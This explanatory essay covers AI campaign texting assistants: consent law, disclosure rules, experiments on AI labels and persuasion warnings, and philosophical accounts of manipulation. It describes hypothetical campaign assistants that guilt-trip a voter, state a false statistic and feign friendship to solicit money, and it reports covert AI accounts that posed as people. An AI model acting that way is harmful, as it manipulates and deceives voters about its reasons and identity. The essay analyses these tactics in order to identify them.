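US federal law on consent mostly covers how people are contacted. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991 restricts certain automated calls, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the detailed rules. According to the FCC's *Rules for Political Campaign Calls and Texts*, a campaign needs a person's prior express consent to text their mobile phone with an autodialler, but not if it sends the message manually. Campaigns are exempt from the national Do Not Call registry.

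The federal consent rule for texts probably doesn't stop a campaign from texting 100,000 voters without asking any of them first. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court limited "autodialler" to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, and software that texts a list of chosen voters usually doesn't. NCLC's *Best Practices in Today's Fast-Changing TCPA Environment*, a guide for consumer lawyers, explains that two federal appeals courts, the Second and Ninth Circuits, have also held that a text is generally not an "artificial or prerecorded voice". But the TCPA allows damages of $500 for each violation, so 100,000 unlawful texts could in theory cost $50 million, or three times that if the violations were deliberate. That risk may help explain why a person still sends the first text in almost all campaigns. State law may be stricter, and the Alliance for Justice's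 *Rules of Robocalling* (2025) notes that some states ban automated texts under most circumstances.

In February 2024 the FCC ruled that a voice generated by AI is "artificial" under the TCPA, so a campaign needs prior express consent before using one to call someone's mobile. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) adds that the rule still applies when a live agent controls the voice. Campaigns can still make up to three such calls to a landline in 30 days without consent. The ruling did not ban AI calls, although news reports sometimes described it that way. It also did not require consent for text that AI writes, as Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024) points out.

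The FCC also accepts very little evidence of consent. Under its precedents, people consent by giving their number without limiting instructions, according to the legal guide *What Political Callers and Texters Need to Know about the TCPA*. So the woman who filled in the form in 2018 would have consented to a call from an AI voice. Later in 2024, the FCC proposed a partial remedy, described in Akin Gump's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements*. When asking for consent, callers would have had to tell people that it might cover AI-generated calls or autodialled texts with AI-generated content. The FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal.

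All of this is less settled in late 2026 than it was two years earlier. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA do not bind courts, so a judge could disagree with the FCC about AI voices or about whether putting a phone number on a form counts as consent. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Wisconsin, held that a text is not a "telephone call" for lawsuits under the TCPA's do-not-call provisions. That ruling matters less to campaigns, which are exempt from the do-not-call registry, but it shows how readily courts now depart from the FCC's interpretations.

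Where the law requires consent, people can withdraw it by any reasonable method. The FCC adopted a "revoke all" rule, under which one request to stop would cover all of a caller's automated calls and texts, including those on unrelated subjects. It has postponed the rule until January 31, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Until then, a voter who opts out of one kind of message may have to opt out of other kinds separately.

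### European rules on political opinions

European law regulates the record much more closely. The GDPR puts data that reveal political opinions in a special category, which organisations may not process unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent. Another allows a party or similar non-profit body to process data about its members, former members and people in regular contact with it, provided it does not disclose the data outside the organisation without their consent. A woman who has ignored a party's emails for eight years is unlikely to count as being in regular contact with it.

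Since October 10, 2025, the EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising has allowed an organisation to use personal data to target online political advertising only if it collected the data from the person and that person gave explicit, separate consent to this use, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2024). Even with consent, the organisation may not profile people using special categories of data, such as political opinion. Osborne Clarke adds that nobody may target a person known to be at least one year below voting age. The regulation's preamble refers to "observed and inferred personal data", which describes the labels that campaign software attaches to replies. An operator in Europe who used the label "weak supporter, worried about hospitals" to pick someone's next advertisement would probably break the rule even if that person had consented.

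The regulation exempts newsletters and similar messages to subscribers if the sender does not use personal data to select who receives which message. A party's monthly email can qualify, but a conversation that adapts to each subscriber's opinions is a poor fit for the exemption. It is less clear whether a text message exchange counts as online advertising at all, so a European party should get legal advice before relying on either reading.

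### Nobody consents to canvassing

Campaigns knock on doors and put up billboards without asking for consent. If they needed consent before trying to persuade anyone, they would reach mostly people who already follow politics, and little-known challengers would suffer most. Another reader of Retraction Watch's report made a similar argument about the Reddit case, saying that a comment's effect comes from its words and that everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym anyway.

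One reply is that AI changes the scale, because labour costs used to limit how often campaigns interrupted people and AI texting removes most of that limit. But leaflets also reach millions without consent, and scale seems to justify limits on volume and an easy way to opt out more than it justifies asking permission before each text.

A better reply is that a campaign assistant can keep a fuller record than a canvasser does. Canvassers usually record a code for the level of support and perhaps a short note. A voter who mentions her mother's illness on the doorstep can expect the canvasser to forget most of it. An assistant can keep every word, and its operator can search thousands of such conversations for people who mentioned illness.

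False identity is the clearest difference between the Reddit accounts and ordinary canvassing. People can discount a leaflet because they know who printed it, but an account posing as a rape survivor hides who is behind it. This deception would be just as wrong if a human volunteer did it, although few volunteers would personally tell 657 such lies in four months.

The objection therefore holds for contact and for open advocacy, which need a named sponsor and a way to refuse more than they need prior permission. It fails for stored opinions and for invented identities. (Whether consent can ever excuse manipulation depends on what manipulation is, which a later check takes up.)

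### A consent check for the example campaign

Suppose the example campaign got 30,000 of its 100,000 phone numbers from its own sign-up forms and bought the other 70,000 from a company that matches phone numbers to voter records. In its first text, the campaign names the candidate, tells people that an AI assistant will answer, and asks what matters to them. It doesn't mention that it stores and labels their replies.

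| | 30,000 who signed up | 70,000 bought numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact | Agreed, if the form covered texts from this candidate | Did not agree, but can opt out |
| Talking with a machine | Agree by replying | Agree by replying |
| Persuasion | Could expect it | Can recognise it and leave |
| Recording and reuse | Did not agree | Did not agree |

The campaign does not have consent to record what any of the 1,000 people who reply write, including its own supporters. It could fix this by briefly asking at the start of the conversation whether it may keep what the person writes and for what purpose. People who refuse should still get their answers, because otherwise consent is not freely given.

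A reviewer would start by checking where the campaign got its phone numbers. If the campaign's vendor promises that everybody on the list opted in, the reviewer can draw 100 numbers at random from the sending log and ask for the sign-up form for each one. If the campaign can produce only 30, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole list with forms is about 21% to 39%, and the vendor's promise is false. For the numbers that do have a form, the reviewer should read the website's wording from the day the person signed up, since the current page may be different.

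The next check is whether the campaign kept texting people who asked it to stop. If 40 of the 1,000 asked in their own words, the reviewer can search for their phone numbers in the later logs of every vendor and every sending number. Even one text sent after a request is worth following up.

Misuse of the records is harder to spot from outside. A reviewer can text the assistant from a new phone number about something distinctive, such as the closure of a particular bus route, and never mention the subject to anyone else. If an allied group later writes to that number about buses, the campaign has probably shared the conversation. In the EU, the reviewer can also use the GDPR to request a copy of everything the campaign holds on the number. In the United States, a reviewer will more often have to ask the campaign for its export logs, its vendor contract and the system prompt, which might falsely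 state that people have consented.

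## Checking what people are told about the machine

A voter who writes back to a campaign agrees only to what she knows at the time, so the next step is to check what the campaign has told her. The campaign can tell her that software will answer, who pays for the software, that it is meant to persuade her, and what information the campaign will keep. Many notices cover only one or two of these.

The timing and wording of the notice also matter. A notice in the opening text reaches voters before they have written anything, so they can consider it when deciding whether to mention something private, such as a parent's illness. A notice that arrives after several exchanges comes too late for that. A website can keep a banner above the chat window throughout, but in a text thread the notice scrolls out of sight, and someone who replies three weeks later may have forgotten it. The term "AI" is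 harder to misread than "virtual assistant", which is also a job title for people who do office work remotely.

### A virtual assistant or the candidate

In Wisconsin, the text about Chris Taylor's record continued, "I'm a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions". That notice came early enough, since voters saw it before they replied. But the message Wisconsin Public Radio quotes does not name the sponsor, Defend Our Courts, or disclose that the group wanted Taylor to win. A reader could guess the aim from the offer to explain why her record "matters", but nothing in the message suggests that the vendor can report voters' worries to its client.

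IONCandidate, by contrast, replies as the candidate, and NPR reports that AI platforms are training bots to sound like the politicians they work for. A voter can learn from an "AI-generated" label that software wrote such a text, but not whether the candidate endorses it. Every later message that uses the word "I" also undercuts the label. A campaign can avoid the problem and give voters the same information by having the assistant write "Reyes opposes the toll road" instead of "I oppose the toll road".

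### What the law requires

The disclosure laws in California and North Dakota are narrower than NPR reports. According to NPR, campaigns in both states must tell people in their first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant.

Legilist's *AB 410* summarises a California law that prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content and so influence their vote. An operator who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Disclosure is therefore a defence rather than a general duty, and a bot that gives accurate answers without disclosing what it is may well be legal. The law may not cover text messages, because the wording reproduced by CalMatters defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website, web application or digital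 application.

A 2025 California bill would have come much closer to the rule NPR describes. It would have required bots to disclose what they are at first contact and to answer questions about their identity truthfully (BillTrack50, *CA AB410*). A committee held the bill back that August, and it did not become law (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 410*, 2025). California did enact a chatbot law in September 2026, but CalMatters lists its subject as customer service (*AB 1609*, 2026).

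North Dakota's law has applied since August 1, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill mandating disclosure of use of artificial intelligence in political communications*. Political content must carry the line "THIS CONTENT GENERATED BY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE" if its maker used AI "to visually or audibly impersonate a human". The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) exempts content that uses AI solely to generate text. The law therefore seems not to cover a texting assistant, even one that writes as the candidate, but it probably covers a phone system with a convincing human voice.

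New Jersey's bill A4729 would fit campaign assistants better. It covers chatbots that use generative AI to give voters election information or to describe a candidate's accomplishments, positions or qualifications, including in school board races. According to a law firm's summary, *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026), the operator would have to identify the content as AI-generated before delivering it, or pay $6,000 for a first offence and $12,000 for each later one. Legilist's *A 4729* lists the bill's referral to the Assembly's appropriations committee on May 11, 2026, as the latest action. The United States has no federal rule on AI transparency, according to Deseret News.

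In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context. The provider of a campaign assistant will often be the vendor rather than the party. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Article 50 began to apply on August 2, 2026, although an amendment that July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They point out that the EU's separate regulation on political advertising goes further by requiring advertisers to label political adverts and name the sponsor, but they read it as not governing chatbots.

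Brazil's Superior Electoral Court has the strictest rule on impersonation. Its Resolution 23.732, from February 2024, lets campaigns use labelled chatbots and avatars to talk with voters but bans any simulated conversation with the candidate or another real person. Under that wording, an assistant that speaks as the candidate is illegal even with a label. The court revises its campaign rules before each election, so an operator should check the version that applies to the current election.

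None of these rules requires a campaign to say that its chatbot is trying to persuade people. Experiments suggest that disclosing this is more likely to change how people respond than disclosing any other fact.

### What an AI label does

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran the most direct test in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot about one of 60 policies. Its instructions were to win support for the policy with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. The researchers randomised only the notice. The chatbot argued the same way with everyone, and participants knew that "a campaign promoting this policy" was behind it.

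| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, on a 0–100 scale |
| --- | --- |
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A card and a constant banner saying that the partner was an AI chatbot | 13.1 points |
| The same, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no detectable difference. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect under 3.7 points would be too small to matter, and their results rule out anything larger. Nearly 98% of participants who saw the label remembered it, but it probably told them nothing new. Even without a label, 98–99% of participants knew they were talking with a chatbot, and almost 30% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing a label.

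That cannot be the full explanation, because labels also failed where readers were unsure who had written the text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy such as paying college athletes. Readers were told that an AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had, or nothing about who wrote it. Of those told nothing, 39% thought a person had written it and 31% thought an AI had. The arguments moved people by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed that by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0). Older readers did respond less well to the AI label than to the human one. The policies were obscure and mostly uncontroversial, so the study is weak evidence about a label on a message about a well-known candidate.

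Older research is more mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from AI than when they were labelled as coming from a person. In another experiment it describes, the label hardly mattered because the messages matched readers' personalities.

Two experiments on conspiracy theories had conflicting results on whether a chatbot persuades people better when it passes as a person, as covert accounts do. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a chatbot that argued against it. They told some participants that the chatbot was an AI and others that it was an "expert", and found no significant difference in how much people's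 beliefs changed. But only 45% of the "expert" group clearly took their partner for a human, while 21% suspected an AI, which weakens the comparison.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, tried harder to deceive people into thinking a chatbot was human. They invented backstories, delayed replies, added spelling mistakes and ran the study only in office hours. Among 554 people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19, confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when they thought they were talking with an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking with a student, journalist or trainee social worker. The same AI system wrote the replies to both groups. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain part of the gap.

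This result calls for some caution because the researchers dropped 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Those who remained may have been more trusting than the people in the AI group, where nobody was screened in this way. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be warier of AI on health matters, and that attitudes to chatbots may have become more negative since the earlier study. If they are right, operators of covert accounts have something to gain from hiding their use of AI, even though a campaign loses almost nothing by labelling an obvious chatbot.

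### What a warning about purpose does

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the participants who moved only 6.3 points had read that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion". They also saw its instructions quoted and were told that it would hide its goal. These participants argued back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They did not become noticeably angrier or leave sooner, but they rated the campaign's methods 0.34 points less acceptable on a seven-point scale than those who saw only the AI label. Some of that difference may have been a reaction to the order to conceal the goal, because the experiment did not test each part of the notice separately. A campaign that never gives such an order might lose less approval.

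A warning can work without revealing anything about the particular chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short paragraph before they talked with a persuasive chatbot. The paragraph explained that language models make unintended errors, that operators can also prompt them "to persuade or manipulate", and that the models may present only one side of an issue. The two studies included 3,208 Americans in total, and covered housing policy in the first and 15 political questions in the second. In the second study, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue.

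Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48% (95% interval 37% to 59.5%), a figure that averages percentages. When they averaged scale points instead, warnings cut persuasion by 2.1 points, and people without a warning moved 8.4 points, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter. The two methods probably give different weight to topics on which people moved a lot. Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, so the warning does not seem to have put people off AI altogether.

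DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested whether ChatGPT persuades people less when they are told it is biased towards the party they oppose. They recruited 2,144 Americans who each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that trade deficits shrink national wealth, and had ChatGPT argue against it truthfully. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. This warning reduced the change in their views by 23%. A stronger version, which added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, reduced it by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%). People who saw the stronger version wrote more and argued more. Both warnings had significantly more effect than a general note about bias that named no party and mentioned that AI companies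 try to correct it.

Longer training can help as well. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that a 15-minute exercise in which people played a language model reduced their odds of giving in to AI persuasion. The exercise raised people's AI literacy scores, but neither those scores nor their trust in AI predicted who would resist, so it is unclear why the exercise worked.

### Machine, persuader or partisan

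In the experiments, labelling a chatbot as a chatbot usually changes little, while warning people that it may be trying to persuade them cuts its effect by between a quarter and a half. This roughly supports the view that people resist a chatbot when they know it is partisan, but not when they know only that it is a machine. The main exception to the finding about chatbot labels is Ballot and colleagues' result, which concerns people who had been fooled into thinking the chatbot was human.

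The evidence on partisanship is less clear. Orchinik and Rand found that people resisted about equally whether or not they knew the chatbot's side. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that naming the opposing party made a difference, but their comparison note reassured people that companies try to correct bias. Knowing that a chatbot will argue for a policy is also different from believing that it belongs to the other party. It seems safest to say that people resist mainly because they know the chatbot is meant to persuade them, and that party hostility may add to their resistance. None of these experiments tested an ordinary "paid for by" line, which names a sponsor and leaves the reader to infer the purpose.

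A notice with a stronger effect isn't necessarily better. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings made people less willing to accept accurate corrections. Among those with strong misconceptions, 22% reversed their view after the stronger warning, compared with 34% without one. A rival could use the same technique to discredit a campaign assistant that gets its facts right. The AI label is worth having even if it changes nobody's opinion, because a voter may want to know whether a person is reading what she writes.

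Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two exchanges, so they could not test whether a notice discourages people from replying. They also warn that people may get used to such notices and stop paying attention to them.

### The dispute over disclosure

Josh Justice of Peerly told NPR that AI texting is "a lot better" with a disclaimer but still "defeats the purpose of what everybody started out doing". He objects that campaigns took up texting so that people could talk with voters, and a disclaimer does not put a person in the conversation. He also wants any campaign that uses such a bot to disclose immediately that it is meant to persuade, which is more than any of the laws above require.

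Tom Carroll of Convos told Deseret News that AI outreach will work only if campaigns are open about using AI instead of volunteers. There is little evidence for this within a single conversation. In most of the experiments, people were persuaded about as much with or without an AI label, and Ballot and colleagues found that hiding the AI was more persuasive. Carroll may be right over a whole campaign, since voters who later discover the AI could turn against the candidate, but the experiments were too short to test this.

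The two men agree that voters should know about the machine, but this is easy to agree on because the label does a campaign so little harm. Carroll's condition does not require a campaign to admit that the software is there to win votes. The Wisconsin message did not include that admission, which would probably do his clients some harm.

Justice's objection rests on a view of what campaigning is for, so evidence about labels cannot settle it. Ben Haynes, a senior partner at Elevate Strategies, shares some of that view. He told Deseret News that campaigns "should always be about people", yet he would accept AI with disclosure as the norm. One weakness in Justice's position is that volunteers in texting programmes often paste in replies that staff wrote for them, so a voter who reaches a person may reach someone who isn't free to say much.

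### A disclosure for the example campaign

Suppose the example campaign belongs to an invented candidate, Dana Reyes. A staff member sends this opening text, which fits into a single message of 160 characters:

> This is Dana Reyes's State Senate campaign. If you reply, an AI will answer, not a person. It is designed to win your vote. What matters to you? You can reply STOP to opt out.

Anyone who replies gets a second notice before the AI answers:

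> The campaign has told this AI to argue for Reyes. It can get facts wrong. May we keep what you write, with your phone number, to plan our campaign? Reply YES or NO. The AI will answer you either way. You can ask to talk to a person at any time. The AI's full instructions are on our website.

The wording about the machine is clear, and the voter sees it before writing anything. It is also accurate about the opening text, which a person sent. A reviewer should still ask the assistant directly, several times and in different words, whether it is human. It should say every time that it is not, including when somebody asks to speak to Dana.

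The sponsor is clear because the campaign runs the system itself. An outside group would need to name itself and say that the candidate does not control it, since most voters would otherwise assume that a text about Reyes comes from Reyes. The campaign should also check whether its state requires a "paid for by" line, which would push the text past 160 characters.

Stating the aim is the part of the notice that most reduces persuasion. If the conversations would otherwise raise support by 3 points, and the notice halves that as it did in Britain, 1,000 conversations win 15 votes instead of 30. The aim is also the easiest part to fake. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such notices should be binding and open to audit, because they depend on what the operator chooses to report. A reviewer can compare the instructions on the website with the system prompt in the vendor's software, and look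 for any instruction to hide the model's purpose.

The question about records is specific and gives people a real choice, but it arrives after the system has already stored the voter's first reply, so a "NO" has to delete that reply as well. It also omits how long the campaign will keep the conversation. If the campaign wants to share the records with its party or an allied group, it needs to ask separately.

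Both notices will be far up the screen if the voter writes back a month later. Another pending New Jersey bill, on AI companions, would make operators repeat their notice at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. That would be tiresome in a text exchange, but the campaign could repeat the first two sentences about the AI whenever a conversation restarts after a day's silence.

The campaign can also measure whether stating the aim so early discourages replies. It would leave "Its job is to win your vote" out of the opening text for a random half of the 100,000 recipients, and the second notice would still tell them the aim before the AI answers. With 50,000 people in each half and a reply rate near 1%, the measured difference in reply rates would be uncertain by about 0.12 percentage points either way. A fall from 500 replies to 400 is 0.2 percentage points, well outside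 that range.

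## Telling manipulation from persuasion

A voter who has read the Reyes campaign's two notices knows that an AI will argue for Reyes and that it may get facts wrong, but not whether it will argue fairly. Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind by giving them reasons they can weigh. Coercion means leaving them only one acceptable option, which a texting assistant can rarely do. Manipulation lies somewhere between the two, and philosophers disagree about where it starts. The disagreement matters in practice because the same transcript can count as manipulative on one account but not on another.

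### Four exchanges from the example campaign

Suppose that four of the 1,000 people who talk to the Reyes assistant have the following conversations.

A renter asks what Reyes would do about housing. The assistant replies that local rents have risen 31% in five years, that Reyes wants to cap yearly increases and that her opponent voted against a cap. All of this is true, but the assistant leaves out that building slowed in a nearby city after it adopted a similar cap.

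The assistant tells a shopkeeper worried about burglary that burglaries fell 40% after Reyes, then a city councillor, got new street lights installed. The actual drop was 4%. Nobody on the campaign wrote the wrong figure, and nobody noticed it.

A woman tells a campaign's AI assistant that her mother has waited nine months to see a specialist, and that she feels bad about visiting her so rarely. A week later, she writes that she may not bother to vote. The assistant answers, "Your mother is still waiting. Please don't let her down again."

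A widower chats with a campaign's AI assistant for three weeks about his late wife's roses. It tells him that it looks forward to his messages and thinks of him as a friend. Then it asks him for $50. The campaign had told him in its notices that the AI was meant to win his vote, but hadn't mentioned money.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily find out by trying to work out what was affecting them. Some weaknesses are common to most people, such as a readiness to follow the crowd, and others are personal, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money.

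The account works best where an operator uses knowledge about a person without her realizing it. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents that described detecting when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertising. If an advertiser did time its ads to such moments, a teenager couldn't tell why an ad appeared when it did. The account also explains why people feel "played" when they discover that someone has manipulated them. They find out that they had misunderstood their own reasons for acting.

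This fits the widower, who knows he is talking to software but not that three weeks of conversation about roses were leading up to a request for money. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. An operator can also disclose the objective but hide the technique. If the campaign had told the widower on the first day that the AI would ask for donations, he still might not have realised that its friendliness was part of the method.

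Open guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk takes one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" until she feels guilty and cancels. In another case Klenk discusses, a worker drinks in front of a rival for promotion, who is a recovering alcoholic, and makes no secret of hoping that she will relapse. Both men seem manipulative, though neither hides anything. Susser and colleagues reply that people who do this openly have usually tried to hide it and failed, and that a target who knows about an influence can take it into account like any other. This may be right about many guilt trips, but it doesn't fit a father who never tried to hide what he was doing.

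Klenk also objects that if manipulation must stay hidden, it stops being manipulation when the victim sees through it. Whether an operator manipulated people would then depend on how alert they were, and governments could treat the problem as one of educating voters. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by treating the attempt to hide an influence as central and requiring the target to be unaware only for the manipulation to succeed. For someone reading transcripts, the attempt is what matters anyway, because the campaign's system did the same thing whether or not the widower saw through the friendship.

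### Faulty beliefs, emotions and desires

Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that to manipulate someone is to try to make theirs "fall short of these ideals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). On this account, manipulation doesn't have to be secret. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, when someone dwells on something that hardly matters to the choice. The classic case is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who leads Othello into false beliefs, baseless suspicion and then jealousy.

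On this view, the message to the daughter is manipulative even if she recognises it as a guilt trip. Her mother's long wait may be a good reason to vote, if Reyes has a plan to shorten waiting times, and the assistant could have described that plan. Instead, it used her guilt about not visiting to urge her to vote in an election that has nothing to do with visits.

Whether the shopkeeper was manipulated depends on whose standard applies. In Noggle's 1996 account, the test is whether the influencer regards the belief as faulty. Nobody on the campaign believed the burglary figure was false, so nobody manipulated him. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, consider whether the belief is in fact faulty, and the shopkeeper's is. On either view, the campaign has given a voter false information, and the next check measures how often such errors happen.

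Nagging is harder to explain on this account. Suppose a campaign texts a woman five times a day until she gives $10, hoping the texts will stop. She may believe nothing false, and her irritation is appropriate. In 2025 Noggle extended his account to cover such cases. He now defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and counts acting against one's own better judgement as a mistake. He argues that pressure works by getting people to do this. But the woman may be right to think that $10 is a fair price for some peace, in which case she has made no mistake.

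### Indifference to a person's reasons

Klenk looks at how the influencer chose the method. On his definition, someone acts manipulatively if they meet two conditions:

- they aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by some method; and
- they disregard whether that method shows the person any reasons she has to do, think or feel it.

Klenk first called this carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he changed the word to "indifference" because "careless" suggested laziness, while many manipulators plan very carefully.

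The definition suits software that operators tune by results. A vendor might try 200 ways of asking for support and keep the one that gets the most pledges, whether it is a sound argument or a guilt trip. Klenk's account also covers the father in Barnhill's example without requiring secrecy. It may cover the shopkeeper too. A campaign that never checks the statistics its model produces seems not to care whether they give anyone a real reason.

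Christiano, in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, raises two difficulties for a close relative of this view. The first is that someone who manipulates with regret, wishing that reasons would work but expecting them to fail, isn't indifferent to reasons. Klenk could answer that the regretful manipulator still picked a method without regard to whether it would reveal reasons. The second difficulty is harder to answer. Suppose the Reyes campaign gave the renter good reasons only because they tested well, and would happily have lied to her if lies had tested better. The campaign has a manipulative character, but it is odd to say that it manipulated her with good reasons, as Klenk's definition seems to imply. Klenk can accept this more easily than most, because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition and thinks that parents often manipulate small children permissibly.

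### Where the accounts disagree

| Exchange | Hidden influence | Faulty beliefs or emotions | Indifference to reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renter: true, one-sided facts | No, if she knows it is advocacy | Only if the omission misleads her | Depends on why the campaign chose these facts |
| Shopkeeper: false statistic | No, if nobody intended it | No by the campaign's standard, yes by an objective one | Yes, if the campaign didn't care about accuracy |
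| Daughter: guilt appeal | Only if she can't tell how it works | Yes | Yes, if the campaign cared only about turnout |
| Widower: feigned friendship | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the campaign cared only about the money |

The widower's case is the clearest, and a campaign should find it easy to rule out. The daughter's case shows why secrecy should not be the only test of manipulation. She can see that the message is meant to make her feel guilty, but she may not realise that software labelled her remark about visits and retrieved it a week later. Susser and colleagues could call that retrieval hidden, but the message would be just as unfair if she knew how her remark had been used.

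The renter's case is closest to ordinary campaigning and is the hardest to judge from the transcript alone. True statements can mislead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes. A voter expects a campaign to leave out the case against its own policy, so the omission alone probably doesn't mislead her. But the assistant would mislead her if she asked whether rent caps had any drawbacks and it said it knew of none, despite having the building figures in its source material.

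### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Most philosophical accounts of manipulation require the manipulator to intend something, but, as *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* points out, algorithms don't seem to have intentions. Micah Carroll and colleagues deal with this by separating four things that definitions of manipulation tend to combine.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would have earned it a better score in training. A model scored in training on how many voters pledged support would have an incentive to use guilt wherever guilt produced pledges, though it might never learn to do so. A model can also pick up manipulative phrases without any such incentive, by imitating novels and web pages.

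Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition doesn't require the system to be conscious, and it separates a guilt trip that comes up once by chance from a systematic pattern. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts in a way that preserves its influence, but researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent.

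Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. One way to measure it is to ask them, but the question may prompt them to say they noticed something. Measuring harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the system, and judging which changes are bad. In politics, that could mean deciding whether moving left or right harms a person.

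A reviewer of a campaign assistant can avoid most of these problems, because the operator's intent is enough. The campaign set up the system to get votes and donations, and it doesn't have to intend each tactic. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a person manipulates if she aims to get someone to do what she wants and is reckless about how she does it. If the Reyes campaign told the model to raise turnout, gave it access to the daughter's earlier messages and never read what it wrote, it was reckless in this sense. Carroll and colleagues also say that talk of a system's intent doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* goes further and requires only that the influence be "non-accidental", not intended, so that one account can cover people, groups and generative AI.

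A manipulative message does not always mean that the campaign was reckless. Suppose the campaign had forbidden guilt appeals, tested for them and read a sample of conversations every day. If one guilt appeal still got through in 1,000 conversations, the daughter would deserve an apology, but it would be harsh to say that the campaign had manipulated her. If 200 conversations contained such messages and the campaign changed nothing, it could no longer point to those precautions as an excuse. It therefore takes many transcripts to show what the operator was willing to tolerate, even though one can show that a message was manipulative.

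### Judging the process as well as the outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) separates harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. If an AI rationally persuades someone to eat a healthier diet and that person then develops an eating disorder, the outcome is harmful even though the process was fair. Manipulation is harmful as a process because it damages people's ability to decide for themselves, even if they end up better off.

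AI companies have mostly written rules about outcomes, such as bans on content that encourages self-harm. Such rules are of little use for campaign persuasion because the main outcome is a vote, and people who disagree about politics will disagree about whether a vote for a particular candidate is a harm. They are more likely to agree on rules about methods, such as that nobody should win votes by faking friendship.

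El-Sayed and colleagues call AI output manipulative when it is likely to change or reinforce what people think or do by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. The definition requires neither secrecy nor intent, so it fits the shopkeeper's false statistic better than Noggle's early account does. Among the mechanisms they list, personalisation does little harm in itself, since giving a renter facts about rent is part of arguing well, but it can make manipulation more effective. They consider rapport riskier because, in their view, an AI has no feelings and so its displays of warmth can always deceive. On this view, the problem in the widower's case began when the assistant called him a friend, well before it asked for money.

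They concede that manipulation and persuasion are hard to separate in practice, because one conversation often mixes the two. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames a client about his body. Judging individual messages therefore makes more sense than labeling a whole conversation.

### Manipulation and political equality

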